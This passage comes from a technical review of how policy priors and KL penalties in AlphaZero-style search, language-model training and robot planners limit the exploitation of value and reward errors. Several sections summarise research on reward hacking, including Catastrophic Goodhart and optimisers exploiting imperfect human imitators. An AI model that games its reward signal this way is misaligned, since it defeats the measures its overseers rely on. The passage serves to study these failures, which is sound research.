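Sensitivity to single evaluations may also have contributed, although they did not test this. In an 800-pass search, RMCTS gives a move with a prior of 0.001 one visit about 80% of the time. If that visit returns a value of 0.9 and the alternative is worth 0.5, y* gives the move about 89% of the weight. RMCTS also uses y* to weight the values it backs up the tree, so one overrated position could dominate its parent's estimate. AlphaZero would need many visits to the move before its average had that much influence. Although RMCTS follows the prior more closely than PUCT when it allocates passes,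 a single value error may distort its estimates more easily.

Frankston and Howard also considered the opposite KL order, which gives a simpler, exponential formula, but expected it to penalise "the least-favored actions too much". Other programs have adopted it. In *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026) call the solution to PUCT's objective "not a very popular operator" and note that Gumbel MCTS, a newer AlphaZero-style search, uses the exponential form instead. That form needs a value for every move, so Gumbel MCTS assigns unvisited moves a mixture of the value network's estimate for the position and the average value of the visited moves. This can leave considerable probability on moves the search has never examined, so Oren and colleagues' program plays only moves it has visited. They also point out that improving a policy against approximate search values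 does not guarantee that its true value improves.

### Accounting for uncertainty in the values

Neither KL order, as described so far, distinguishes a well-measured value from a poorly measured one. Weichart's paper of December 2025 offers a general method for adding a prior to search rules that lack one. The method expresses a rule's exploration bonus as a function of visit shares, finds the penalty whose derivative gives that bonus, and replaces it with a divergence from the prior. Differentiating again produces the new selection rule. Weichart applied this to bandit rules that track how much a move's returns vary. The variant closest to PUCT is

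Q(a) + c₁ · P(a) · σ(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)) + c₂ · P(a) · log N / (1 + n(a))

where σ(a) is the standard deviation of the returns seen through move a. The corresponding objective has two KL penalties, one of them weighted by σ(a), and their multipliers fall at different rates. With 64 passes per search on small Atari-style games, this rule trained better policies than PUCT on two games with random events, Asterix and Seaquest, and did about as well on the deterministic ones.

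Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, accounted for uncertainty in a rule that uses the opposite KL order. The rule gives less weight to a move's estimated advantage when its variance is high, and in board games it assumes that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of visits. In 9×9 Go, replacing the exponential rule in Gumbel AlphaZero raised playing strength by about 108 Elo after training. The lead grew to 277 Elo with an extra network output that estimated the value of each move. With that output and fixed networks, their search was stronger than PUCT at every budget they tested in 9×9 Go and chess. The comparison changed several parts of the search at once, so it does not show how much the KL order contributed.

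Variance is a poor indicator of the errors most likely to cause evaluator exploitation. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues derived their rule for independent errors that average to zero. If a value network overrates every position after a knight sacrifice, its errors are correlated and don't average to zero. Its estimates may agree closely, so Weichart's σ(a) stays small, and Oren, Vadocz and colleagues' rule treats them as more reliable with each further visit.

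## How explicit KL constraints compare

PUCT's penalty for departing from the policy prior is a by-product of a formula that its designers wrote for another purpose. Elsewhere, designers add KL penalties deliberately. The best-known example is language-model training, where a reward model scores outputs and a KL penalty holds the language model close to a reference policy, usually its own earlier version. Training maximises

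average reward − β · KL(π, π₀)

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the reference policy and β is the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy, which has the exponential form given earlier for this KL order: it multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(R/β), where R is the output's reward, and rescales the results to add up to one.

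*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy π₀ as a Bayesian prior and the reward as evidence. AlphaZero's policy prior is not a prior in this sense.

Three other designs are closer to AlphaZero because they include a search or planner. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) keeps game search close to human play. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) train simulated robots that plan their movements.

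| Method | Strength of penalty | What it covers | When it acts | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUCT in AlphaZero | Fades with visits | Each position separately | During search, in training and matches | Retrained on search results |
| Language-model training | Fixed | Whole output | Training | Frozen |
| Jacob and colleagues, chess and Go | Fades with visits | Each position separately | Play | Frozen human imitation |
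| Jacob and colleagues, Diplomacy | Fixed | One turn | Play | Frozen human imitation |
| Lin and colleagues | Fixed after an initial period | Each step | Training | Stored planner results |
| Serra-Gomez and colleagues | Fixed | Each step, summed over the episode | Training | Retrained on planner results |

### What the differences do to an overrated move

A fixed KL weight β limits how much any reward can raise the probability of an unlikely output. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exponential formula multiplies an output's reference probability by at most exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β = 0.1. An output with a reference probability of one in a million can therefore reach only about 2%, however badly the reward model overrates it. PUCT has no such limit, because its corresponding weight keeps falling as the search runs. A fixed weight also holds back excellent outputs that have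 a low reference probability.

A KL penalty on a whole output adds up over its steps. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) shows that, for multi-step decisions, a policy's shortfall from the best regularised value exactly equals the penalty weight times the policy's expected KL divergence from the optimal policy, summed over the steps. PUCT instead applies a separate penalty at each position, and the values it passes up the tree don't include the penalties from positions further down.

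In the earlier example, the knight sacrifice and the quiet follow-up each have a prior of 0.01, so if Black's reply is forced, the whole line has a prior probability of 0.0001. If the value network rates the line 0.4 above everything else, a fixed penalty with β = 0.1 raises its probability to about 0.5%. PUCT with a constant c needs about 48 million visits to find the line, but by then its multiplier is far too small to stop it from playing the line.

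A KL penalty applied during training shapes the policy network but does not limit a later search that uses it. PUCT's penalty acts during the search, so it also applies to value errors that the program first encounters in a match.

Retraining the reference policy lets small departures build up. For example, a value error could give the earlier move, whose prior is 0.001, its apparent advantage of 0.05. PUCT's objective then gives the move about 13% after 800 visits. If the policy network learns the result of each search exactly, the next three searches give the move 40%, 65% and 82%. With a frozen reference policy, it would stay at 13%. But as AlphaZero plays the move more often in training, the value network also trains on more results that contradict its estimate, so retraining the prior can also help correct the error.

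### Chess and Go searches that stay close to human play

Jacob and colleagues used ordinary PUCT search with networks trained on human games. For chess they used Maia, a family of networks that imitate Lichess players of particular ratings, and for Go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. They gave each search 50 passes and varied c; a larger c keeps the search closer to the human policy. They measured how often the search's preferred move matched the human's and how often the search beat the same network playing without it.

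The chess results below are for the Maia network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999. Each win rate comes from 1,000 games and counts a draw as half a win.

| Value of c | Chess: human moves predicted | Chess: win rate | Go: human moves predicted | Go: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
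| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

The search predicted human moves best at c = 2, and it played much better than the network alone at every setting. Jacob and colleagues score games from −1 to 1, so their c = 2 corresponds to c = 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to AlphaZero's 1.25. Search improved predictions most for stronger players and longer time limits, as one would expect if people calculate more when they have the skill and the time. The human reference policy was essential to the accuracy. KataGo's networks, which learned by self-play, matched only about 35% to 43% of the professionals' moves.

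The win rates are also evidence that a weaker pull towards the prior did not let the search exploit its value network. Exploitation should have made playing strength level off or fall as c decreased, but strength kept rising, even though the value networks had learned only from human games.

This is a mild test, however. With 50 passes, a move needs a prior of about 2% to get a visit even if it looks as good as the leading move, whatever the value of c, so the search would hardly ever have examined very unlikely moves at any of these settings. The program also played only against the network without search, which is a poor way to test whether it has become easier to exploit.

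### Does the penalty grow or shrink with the search?

Jacob and colleagues cite the theorem of Grill and colleagues but describe the regularisation strength as proportional to c · √N. Grill and colleagues have it falling roughly as c/√N. The difference comes from whether the objective uses total or average values. Multiplying the falling version by N gives

Σ n(a) Q(a) − c · √N · KL(P, π)

where π is the visit distribution. The penalty's multiplier now grows as √N, but the first term is a total over all visits and grows as N. The penalty still becomes less important relative to the values, and the best π is the same as before.

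The main text of Jacob and colleagues' paper combines the growing multiplier with average values, which is inconsistent. It also mistakenly adds the KL term instead of subtracting it. The appendix gives the multiplier as c · √N/(k + N), which falls in long searches, and sets k to zero.

A numerical check also favours the falling version, c/√N. At c = 2 with 49 visits below the root, c/√N is 0.29 and c · √N is 14. Suppose two moves have equal priors, and one certainly wins while the other certainly loses. A multiplier of 0.29 gives the winning move 93%, while 14 gives it only 54%. A search held that close to the prior could hardly have beaten the network without search in 88% of chess games.

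The choice of k matters in short searches. Grill and colleagues set it to the number of legal moves, which can reach 362 in Go. With 49 visits, that would reduce the multiplier from 0.29 to 0.034. Jacob and colleagues set k to zero because adding an imaginary visit for every legal move greatly overstates how much the search has done. The choice of k does not affect the move-matching and win-rate results, which come from ordinary PUCT searches.

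### A fixed penalty in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players reveal their orders simultaneously, so ordinary tree search does not apply. Jacob and colleagues instead wrote piKL-Hedge, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts each player's policy against the others'. It subtracts λ · KL(π, τ) from a player's expected reward, where π is the player's policy and τ is a policy trained on human games. Over many iterations, π approaches the same exponential form as in language-model training, with each action's average value as the reward and λ as the penalty weight.

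The designer chooses λ, which stays fixed however long the algorithm runs. The order of the KL arguments is the reverse of PUCT's. Jacob and colleagues chose this order for convenience and found that the exact form mattered less than having some reasonable regularisation.

With λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that policy. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than searches without the penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better. In games with players drawn from a pool of eight programs, it averaged 32.9% of the score, compared with 31.3% for an unregularised search using the same networks. That 1.6-point lead is small given the standard error of 0.7 points on each figure.

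A fixed penalty slightly improved play in Diplomacy, whereas in chess and Go the weakest setting played best. The improvement may not have come from preventing evaluator exploitation, because success in Diplomacy depends on other players' cooperation, and Jacob and colleagues suggest that human-like play helps in a population that includes human-like programs. Even the searches without a penalty considered at most 30 actions per player, all likely under the human policy. That shortlist may have done more than the KL term to keep the search away from strange actions. The algorithm's formal guarantee is much weaker, because it limits the long-run KL divergence to the range of rewards divided by λ. With a range of 1 and λ = 0.001, the limit is 1,000, which allows almost any policy.

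### Value errors when the planner and policy differ

TD-MPC2 is a reinforcement-learning program for continuous control, such as making a simulated humanoid run. It learns a policy, a value network and a model of how its actions change the world. To choose an action, its planner samples many short action sequences, predicts their results, adds the value network's estimate of what follows, and shifts its sampling towards the best sequences. In the settings Serra-Gomez and colleagues list, the planner looks three steps ahead and takes only 24 of its 512 candidate sequences from the learned policy. It is not penalized for departing from that policy, so it is much freer to do so than PUCT.

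Lin and colleagues compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns its learned policy earned, averaged over 100 episodes. The overestimate was 15% on a simple hopping robot with four action dimensions and 231% on a trotting dog. On two humanoid tasks with 61 action dimensions, it was 746% and 2,159%. The errors on the harder tasks didn't shrink towards zero as training continued.

Lin and colleagues attribute the value network's errors to a mismatch between the learned policy and the planner that collects the training data. The value network estimates the results of following the policy, but the planner usually chooses better actions, so the data contain few examples of what happens after the policy's own choices. Errors in the value of those choices go uncorrected, and later value estimates build on them. This is nearly the opposite of the more obvious explanation, that the planner selects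 states the value network overrates.

Their toy example has two final states, one of them overrated. A planner that starts near the good state always goes there and never discovers the error. When it starts elsewhere, the same error misleads it. A greedy policy would go to the overrated state, receive the poor reward and correct the estimate. Exploiting an error during training can therefore be useful, because it produces the data needed to correct it.

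To reduce the mismatch, Lin and colleagues left the planner alone and trained the policy to stay close to it. The policy maximises the average of

Q(s, a) − α · log π(a|s) + β · log μ(a|s)

over its own actions, where μ is the planner's distribution as stored when it collected the data. If α equals β, the last two terms amount to a KL penalty of −β · KL(π, μ). The change took fewer than ten lines of code. They switched the penalty on only after the value estimates had passed a small threshold, because constraining the policy from the outset sometimes made learning fail.

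Value estimates became much more accurate on all four tasks. Across 14 humanoid tasks, average return at the end of training more than doubled. The new program was only slightly better on seven dog and humanoid tasks from an older benchmark. The strength of the penalty seemed to matter little, since on two tasks a weak penalty and pure imitation of the planner both worked about as well as the standard setting.

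AlphaZero avoids most of this mismatch without an added constraint because both of its networks learn from the search's own games. Some of its resistance to value errors may therefore come from its training loop rather than from PUCT's narrow exploration. These robot experiments don't separate the two effects in a game program, but they show that a planner and a learned value network can perform badly together when the training loop lets the policy drift from the planner.

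### Between pure value-seeking and pure imitation

PO-MPC, a framework Serra-Gomez and colleagues introduced in October 2025, places such methods on one scale. The learned policy maximises its estimated value minus λ times its KL divergence from a reference policy that represents the planner. Setting λ to zero gives TD-MPC2. As λ grows without limit, the method becomes BMPC, an earlier program whose policy imitates its planner. AlphaZero's policy training is at the BMPC end because its policy network only learns to imitate the search.

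The reference policy can be the planner's stored results, as in Lin and colleagues' method, or a separate network that PO-MPC keeps retraining to imitate those results. The stored results come from many old versions of the planner and may differ for the same state. The separate network smooths out these differences, and on average it did at least as well as using the stored results directly.

The table gives final returns, each an average of the middle half of five runs. The last row combines the humanoid benchmark's tasks.

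| Task | TD-MPC2 (λ = 0) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 9 | BMPC (λ → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, trotting | 911 | 957 | 943 | 945 | 939 |
| Humanoid, running | 149 | 899 | 907 | 884 | 828 |
| Humanoid, simple balancing | 66 | 69 | 363 | 690 | 87 |
| Humanoid, sliding | 174 | 451 | 733 | 620 | 314 |
| Humanoid, maze | 275 | 234 | 347 | 354 | 350 |
| Humanoid tasks combined | 255 | 532 | 723 | 744 | 590 |

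Intermediate penalties had the best combined scores, but the 95% intervals are wide, running from 417 to 917 for λ = 1 and from 261 to 868 for BMPC. Serra-Gomez and colleagues attribute the poor results at low λ to the mismatch, and those at the BMPC end to a policy that settles too early on one way of acting.

These results also help explain why Lin and colleagues found that the constraint's strength hardly mattered. They tested it on two tasks, dog trotting and humanoid running. Serra-Gomez and colleagues also found little difference between a moderate penalty and pure imitation on those tasks, but they found a large difference on balancing and sliding. The PO-MPC experiments measured returns, not value errors, so they do not establish that better value estimates caused the gains.

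### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if extreme errors in the reward are common enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study language-model training in which the learned reward equals true usefulness plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare more slowly than exponentially, some policies get arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the reference policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

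If, for example, the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t², one output in a trillion has an error above a million. A policy that copied the reference policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise picked one of those outputs would have a KL divergence from the reference of at most 0.001 × ln(10¹²), or about 0.03. Its average reward would still rise by about 1,000 or more, though almost all of its outputs would be as useful as before.

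With a light tail, where the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), each choice of an output with an error above t adds about t to the KL divergence, so choosing these outputs raises reward only about as much as it raises divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty can make the optimal policy arbitrarily useful. They searched for outputs that existing reward models score highly and found results consistent with light tails, but they warn that future reward sources may have heavier ones.

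### What changes when values are bounded

The heavy-tailed result does not apply directly to a game, because a value network that estimates winning chances cannot return more than 1. Making 0.1% of outputs extreme would therefore gain at most 0.001. An overestimate as large as TD-MPC2's 2,159% is also impossible at an even position, where the true winning chance is 0.5 and the estimate can be at most 100% too high.

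The reassuring half of the theorem does not apply here either. Usefulness can become arbitrarily high only if it has no maximum, but winning chances have one. A light tail limits how large the errors are but not where they occur, so a bounded error can still lose the game. In the earlier knight-sacrifice example, weakening the KL penalty leads the program to replace a move worth 0.55 with one worth 0.20.

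Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-JEPA*, prove a result that fits bounded values better. They study planners for simulated robots whose learned model becomes unreliable on actions unlike its training data. If no prediction error exceeds B, then

average error on the planner's first candidates ≤ average error on training actions + B · √(KL/2)

where KL is the divergence of the training actions' distribution from the planner's initial distribution. This is the same order as in PUCT's objective, with the trained distribution first. Their program learns a new set of actions with a KL term that brings the two distributions together. Average success at reaching goals 80 steps away rose from 42% to 62% with the same planner, and the gains disappeared when they removed the KL term.

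In a game with B = 1, the inequality limits how much value error a search can add by moving away from the prior. In the earlier example of a move overrated by 0.05, with a prior of 0.001, PUCT's optimum after 800 visits has a KL divergence of about 0.13, so the average error can rise by at most 0.25. When the same move looks 0.4 better, the divergence is about 2.2 and the bound exceeds 1, so it restricts nothing. Couso Coddou and colleagues similarly note that the bound no longer applies directly to their planner once it starts to concentrate on the candidates that scored best. The guarantee is therefore weakest after the search has found something that looks very good, which is when evaluator exploitation is most likely.

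### When the reference policy only imitates

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) identifies a different weakness, which does not depend on extreme rewards. Developers want to keep a system close to a trusted person's behaviour, but they have only a model that imitates that person. A Bayesian imitator, which weighs every explanation of the person's behaviour that fits the data, assigns some probability to actions the person would never take because it cannot rule them out. An optimiser can take those actions with only a modest KL divergence from the imitator.

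For example, if the imitator gives 1% probability to a behaviour that the person would never show, a policy that always chooses it has a KL divergence from the imitator of only ln(100), or about 4.6. Its divergence from the person's actual policy would be infinite. The divergence from the imitator need not grow much with the length of the output either, because after an odd beginning, a Bayesian imitator may raise its probability that the person behaves oddly, and so give more probability to further odd behaviour.

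Bounding the reward does not remove this problem, since the fault is in the reference policy. The problem applies most directly to Jacob and colleagues' searches, which rely on imitations of human players. AlphaZero's policy network imitates its own search rather than a trusted person, but it also has to assign priors in positions unlike any it has trained on. Those priors, whether high or low, may reflect a lack of experience more than evidence about the move.

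This weakens the earlier argument that two unlikely moves protect the search for tens of millions of visits. That calculation used a prior of 0.01 for the quiet follow-up after the knight sacrifice. If players in the training games sacrificed a knight only when they had a good follow-up, the policy network may give the quiet move a high prior instead. The search would then reach the overrated position after about 3,000 visits rather than 48 million, if the other assumptions stay the same. Experiments would be needed to show how often policy networks do this after unsound sacrifices.

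The paper's remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which withholds probability from actions that the person might never take. Its probabilities can add up to less than one, and the system asks for help when it is too uncertain. The paper proves that if the imitator is cautious enough, a KL constraint to it is at least as strong as one to the trusted person's own policy. But there may be no policy that stays close to such a cautious imitator, so the system may keep needing human oversight. In AlphaZero-style search, the equivalent would be a prior of zero for any move the policy network is unsure about. PUCT would then never examine those moves, including the good ones, and the program could not ask anyone for help during a match.

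## Experiments that replace or switch off the prior

Replacing a learned prior with a uniform one usually makes a program play worse because the search is spread over more moves. It takes longer to look ahead, and it reaches more moves that the evaluator may overrate. Researchers have to distinguish these two effects.

Testing the program with a larger search budget and with a perfect model helps show why the loss occurs. If the loss comes only from slower search, a larger budget should shrink it and a perfect model should leave it about the same. If the search is exploiting errors, extra visits should help little or even do harm, and a perfect model should remove much of the loss.

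### AlphaGo without its policy network

In an early test of this kind, AlphaGo's developers played versions of the program against each other, each with a different combination of the policy network, the value network and fast simulated games, allowing about five seconds per move. The full program won at least 95% of its games against the other versions. Removing the policy network made the program much weaker, even when it kept the value network and the simulated games.

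One possible reason for relying on a policy prior is that it saves computation. The policy network rates all the moves in a single evaluation, whereas using the value network to evaluate the position after every legal move would take up to 361 evaluations in Go. In an informal game against the professional Fan Hui, AlphaGo's policy network gave a prior of 35% to the move the search went on to choose, compared with about 0.3% under a uniform prior.

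Another explanation is that some kinds of move are worth a few visits despite a low estimated value, because they usually fail but occasionally win the game. A policy network can learn to pick them out, so in this explanation too, the prior helps by allocating visits well.

The third explanation is evaluator exploitation. In a lost position, the search may choose moves that keep the value network's score too high instead of moves that improve the real chances of winning.

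AlphaGo's results don't settle which explanation is right. The test held thinking time fixed, so the versions without the policy network couldn't make up for slower search by running longer, and it measured playing strength, not value errors. Those versions took their priors from a small, fast move predictor based on local patterns of stones and a few other features, so the test compared a strong prior with a weak one, not a uniform one. The policy network also greatly strengthened the version that evaluated positions only by simulated games, which had no value network to exploit, although simulated games produce errors too. Most of the gain therefore probably came from better use of the visits.

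### Where MuZero's model makes errors

He, Moerland and Oliehoek (2023) came closer to separating the two effects in *What model does MuZero learn?* They studied MuZero and its learned model on three single-player tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and playing the Atari game Breakout. In the revised version of the paper, they trained 30 agents on each of the first two tasks and 20 on Breakout, using different random seeds, and saved the networks at several stages of training.

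To measure the model's accuracy, they started from a situation the agent had actually reached, chose a sequence of actions, and compared the rewards the model predicted with the rewards the true simulator gave:

error = | Σ γᵏ r(k) − Σ γᵏ u(k) |

Here r(k) is the true reward k steps ahead, u(k) is the predicted reward, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. This measurement does not use the value network.

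When the agent chose the actions, the error was close to zero for short sequences and grew with their length. He et al. then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two tasks, by how likely the agent was to choose it. In all three tasks, the error grew as the sequences became less likely.

This is direct evidence for one of the explanation's three claims, that evaluations are less reliable away from trained play, but it applies to a learned model of what happens next, not to a value network. The measure also doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, and a search can exploit only overestimates. In Cart Pole, most of the errors on unlikely sequences are probably overestimates. The agent earns a point for each step the pole stays up and, once trained, seldom drops it, so a model that has learned to predict a point per step will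 overrate the sequences that drop it.

Good plans can be unfamiliar too. He and colleagues used the model from one stage of an agent's training to predict the results of its behaviour at another stage. Each model was most accurate for its own stage, and in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander the early models made large errors about the later, better behaviour. A search with such a model may miss an improvement because the model does not predict its benefits. In Breakout, there was no clear pattern over five steps, perhaps because the agent receives so few rewards in that time.

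### Learned and uniform priors, with learned and true models

The planning experiment tested all four combinations of prior (learned or uniform) and environment model (learned model or true simulator). The true simulator has no errors to exploit, so any drop in performance from using the uniform prior there comes from slower search. With the learned model, the drop also includes any harm from reaching actions that the model predicts badly. The difference between the two drops is an estimate of that harm.

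He and colleagues took the value network out of the search to isolate the model. When the search reached a new position, it played random actions inside the model and added up the rewards, looking at most 16 steps ahead in Cart Pole and 4 in Lunar Lander.

In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, replacing the policy prior with a uniform one hurt performance more with the learned model than with the true simulator. Extra visits quickly closed the gap with the true simulator but did not seem to do so with the learned model. After 2,000 training steps in Cart Pole, for example, uniform-prior search in the true simulator kept improving as the budget grew, possibly even at 64 passes, while in the learned model it stopped improving at a much smaller budget. Both comparisons indicate that part of the loss came from errors in the learned model.

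Breakout was an exception, as the gap there was no larger for the learned model. Uniform-prior search inside the learned model had some success in Cart Pole but failed in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In the paper's first version, which used ten Breakout agents with less training, uniform-prior search also had some success there.

He et al. conclude that the prior not only speeds up the search but also limits how much model error enters it. The larger gap between the learned and uniform priors under the learned model is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because it could arise even if the prior did not steer the search away from any error. Suppose the model were equally wrong about every action, so that its values were noise. A search with the learned prior would still play reasonably well, because its visits would roughly follow the policy network's preferences, while a search with a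 uniform prior would play almost at random. In the true simulator, both could play well given enough visits.

Lunar Lander may be partly a case of this. No kind of planning worked with the learned model there, and more training did not help. The four-step limit was also so short that, late in training, even search in the true simulator did no better than the policy network alone.

A further comparison in Cart Pole, between the search's simulated paths and the agent's usual behaviour, addresses this objection. He and colleagues found that with the learned prior, the simulated paths were closer to that behaviour, and the model's errors along them were smaller. They measured closeness by both KL divergence and total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. So in this task, the prior led the search towards sequences that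 the model predicted more accurately.

But Cart Pole is very different from chess. A chess program has the exact rules, so its search always computes the result of a move correctly. Its errors are in the value network, which this experiment replaced with random play. Random play also includes unlikely actions, so even the search with the learned prior evaluated states partly through sequences that the model predicts badly. The experiment may therefore understate the prior's benefit.

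None of the three tasks has an opponent either, so the experiment could not test whether search with a uniform prior also corrects some errors by finding unlikely refutations sooner.

### Breadth-first search with a true simulator

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed the prior from the search but kept the value network. They trained MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Sokoban and 9×9 Go. On every task except Go, they then replaced the trained agent's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version passed the highest value it found up the tree instead of an average, and played the action with the highest value instead of the one with the most visits.

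Performance collapsed with any amount of breadth-first search, even when the search used the true simulator, which left the value network as the only learned component. Sokoban has five actions, so five visits are enough to evaluate the position after each one. An agent that did this and took the action with the highest value played much worse than the policy network alone.

Breadth-first search examined every available action and still did worse than a program that did not search at all, so slower search is a poor explanation. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value network makes larger errors on actions the policy rarely takes, and that breadth-first search encounters those errors because it tries every action. They expect the same problem in any planner that uses a value network without a policy prior in tasks where rewards are rare.

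Small value errors, spread evenly over all the actions, could produce the same collapse. A wasted step in Sokoban can often be reversed, so it may lower the position's true value only slightly. If each step of delay lowers the value by 1%, stepping the wrong way and back lowers it by about 2%, and an error of that size in the value network's estimate is enough to rank the wrong action first. The policy network learned directly which action to take, so it would not depend on such small differences. In that case, the prior would help by supplying information that the value network lacks rather than by protecting the search from badly overrated moves.

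The breadth-first search in this experiment dropped the prior, but it also dropped value averaging and the choice of moves by visit count. Those two may each limit the damage from a value error, so the collapse shows the combined effect of losing all three. Ordinary PUCT with a uniform prior would have been a cleaner test.

### When longer searches do worse

In another experiment, Hamrick and colleagues kept the prior and lengthened the search. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of Minipacman, a simplified Ms Pacman, and tested them on new mazes. With the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 passes per move and then dropped sharply. With the true simulator, search helped more, but scores began to fall at 3,125 passes.

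The simulator made no errors, so Hamrick and colleagues attribute the second fall to the value network and the policy prior. They suggest that it was milder than the collapse under breadth-first search because the prior kept the search closer to the agent's usual behaviour. The pattern fits the earlier calculations, in which a low prior makes the search slower to find an overrated move but does little to stop the search from exploiting it afterwards.

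It does not prove this, because a longer search also looks further ahead. Even if every step along a line is likely, the position at the end may be unlike anything in training. The scores do not show whether the harmful evaluations followed low-prior actions or were just deeper in the tree.

On the agents' training tasks, long searches did little harm. With the learned model, the median score at 625 passes per move was 4.7 percentage points lower than at the agents' normal budgets. With the true simulator, searches of 25 to 625 passes gained a median of about 2 points. Ms Pacman scores more than doubled, but the simulator also gave the search hidden information, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again. The value network was therefore good enough for these searches on familiar tasks, at least while the prior guided them.

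### What search adds after training

Hamrick and colleagues also measured where MuZero benefits from search. They trained versions that used the full search to produce the policy network's training targets, to choose actions during training, or for both. Versions that didn't use the full search for targets used a one-step lookahead instead. The scores below are medians across the eight tasks, on a scale where 0 is a randomly initialised policy and 100 is full MuZero.

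| Full search for training targets | Full search for choosing training actions | Search at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7 |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5 |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. After training, the policy network alone reached about nine-tenths of full MuZero's score. In a separate comparison that left out Go, search at test time added 7.4 points. It improved results strongly only on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a double pendulum, and 9×9 Go.

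A good score from a search with the learned prior is therefore weak evidence that its evaluator is sound. On most of these tasks, a search that only repeated the policy network's choices would also have scored well. Replacing the prior removes that competence along with any protection, which is another reason to interpret the losses from a uniform prior cautiously. Go is a more demanding test because search greatly improves on the policy network there, as it did in AlphaGo Zero.

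Hamrick and colleagues also tried tying the search more closely to the prior. They applied PUCT only at the root and, below it, sampled actions from the policy network's probabilities. Policy networks trained with this search were as good as those trained with the original search on every task except 9×9 Go, where they were weaker. The ability to overrule the prior below the root seems to matter mainly in the hardest games, so a safeguard that removed it would do the most harm in the kind of game AlphaZero was built for.

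### Switching a prior on and off in training and in play

The experiments with uniform priors and breadth-first search changed the search only after training. *When Search Teaches Style* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) varied a prior separately in training and in play. The experiments used full-sized Go and 9×9 Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row.

They switched a set of hand-written rules on and off, not the learned prior. The rules pick out forcing moves, such as blocking a row in Gomoku or saving a group of stones from capture in Go. In the soft version, the rules multiplied the prior of these moves by up to about 11 in Gomoku and 55 in Go, before rescaling. In the hard version, the search could consider only forcing moves when any existed. Both versions acted only at the root. With the rules off, the program was an ordinary AlphaZero-style search using its learned policy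 prior.

Li and colleagues trained one group of networks without the rules, one with the soft version and one with the hard version. They tested each group on positions that require a particular defence, with 32 passes per search. The table gives the share of positions in which the program found a correct defence.

| Rules in training | Rules in play | Gomoku | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 13.8% | 0.6% |
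| None | Hard | 100% | 99.4% |
| Soft | Off | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Hard | Off | 26.3% | 33.8% |
| Hard | Hard | 100% | 99.6% |

Networks trained with the hard rules still did much better than those trained without any rules when the rules were switched off during play. In Gomoku, the usual comparison between a program that always had the rules and one that never had them would show a gain of 86 points, but only about 13 remained with the rules switched off during play. In Go, 33 of 99 points remained.

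These gains come from finding a good move within a small budget, not from avoiding an overrated one. In Go, the networks trained without the rules gave the correct defences a combined prior of only 0.3%. A search of 32 passes will hardly ever try a move that unlikely, so a narrow search was a handicap for defences the networks had not been trained to find. Training with the hard rules raised the prior to 24%, and the search then gave those moves 24% of its visits, so at this budget it did little more than follow its prior.

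The learned improvement also depended on familiar arrangements of stones. In one Gomoku training run, the network trained with the hard rules found 17.3% of the defences in the kinds of positions it had trained on, compared with none for the network trained without the rules. On new arrangements, the figures were 4.5% and 3.2%. The hard rules, when switched on, still gave a correct defence in 97% of the new positions. So a policy prior may be least informative in unusual positions, where a value network is also likely to be unreliable.

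On these new positions, the soft rules at first produced a correct defence about as often as the hard rules, but by the end of training they did so only 55% to 61% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this decline to the networks' growing confidence. A limited multiplier can't make up for a learned prior that is close enough to zero, so an experiment that only adjusts a confident prior may leave most of its influence in place.

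The programs were weak, so the size of the effects may be quite different in a strong program. The Go networks had learned from only about 1,300 self-play games. Li and colleagues also consider their three training runs per condition too few to credibly estimate the variation between runs.

Their design nevertheless shows a limitation of the MuZero experiments. A prior used in training affects both the moves that the policy network learns to imitate and the positions that the games reach. Li and colleagues did not separate these two effects, but the second also determines the training data for a value network or a learned model. He and colleagues switched to a uniform prior only after training, so the model they tested had been trained on data from searches with a learned prior. Its large errors on unlikely actions may partly result from how few of those actions the data included.

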